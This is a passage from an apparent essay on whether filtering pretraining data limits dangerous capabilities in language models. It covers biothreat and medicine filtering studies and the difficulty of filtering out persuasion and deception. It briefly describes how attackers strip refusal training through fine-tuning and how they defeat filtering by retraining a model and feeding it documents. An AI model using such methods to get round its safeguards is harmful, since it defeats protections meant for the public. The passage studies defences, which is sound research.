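The attempts to put the knowledge back are more informative. Developers usually try to make a model safe after pretraining, for example by training it to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with a copy of the model can usually undo such safeguards within a few hundred steps of further training, which is what we would expect from Yudkowsky's example of the red and blue cars. The filtered models, however, resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

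The 300 million tokens are equivalent to about 2,000 books, and a person with any general ability to learn would know the subject well long before finishing them. But small language models learn far less from each page than people do, and 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models originally trained on. So the result shows that a small model can't relearn a field without a lot of additional training. A much larger model might need less.

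The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles how a model processes harmful text, helped prevent this. But none of their defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant documents. Finding an answer in a passage takes mostly reading comprehension, which the models had learned from other text, whereas on the specialist position we might have expected a model with no background in a field to make poor use of documents about it.

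In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) later filtered training data more precisely, removing individual tokens where O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, and harmed other abilities less. Their largest filtered models were roughly as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computation.

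Filtering also became more effective as the models got larger. If larger models could work out much of medicine from chemistry, biology and everyday knowledge, we would expect filtering to become less effective. This is some evidence against the single-skill position. However, the factor of 7,000 compares filtered models with unfiltered models of the same size, so the larger filtered models may still have known more medicine than the smaller ones. The largest commercial models might also be able to infer things that these models couldn't.

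Persuasion and deception would be much harder to filter out of training data than virology. A list of technical terms finds most of the relevant virology documents, but persuasion and deception appear in novels, emails, court records and histories, with no specialized vocabulary to search for. To keep a model from learning anything about manipulating people, a developer would have to remove a large share of what people have written about each other. So even if the mixed position is right, filtering may limit a model's skill in a technical field but do little to limit its skill with people.

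Both filtering studies were about knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues' models were not trained as agents, so neither study shows what happens to general steering skill when the knowledge is missing. A developer could test this with a harmless subject such as beekeeping. They would remove everything about beekeeping from the training data, train a model on the rest, and then train one copy of it as a software agent while leaving another copy without that training. Both copies would get the same beekeeping manuals and run a simulated apiary for a year. The specialist position predicts that the software training should make almost no difference to how well the apiary does. The mixed position predicts that it should help, and help much more with the manuals than it would without them. The single-skill position predicts that the software agent should soon do nearly as well as one that had read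 about bees from the start.
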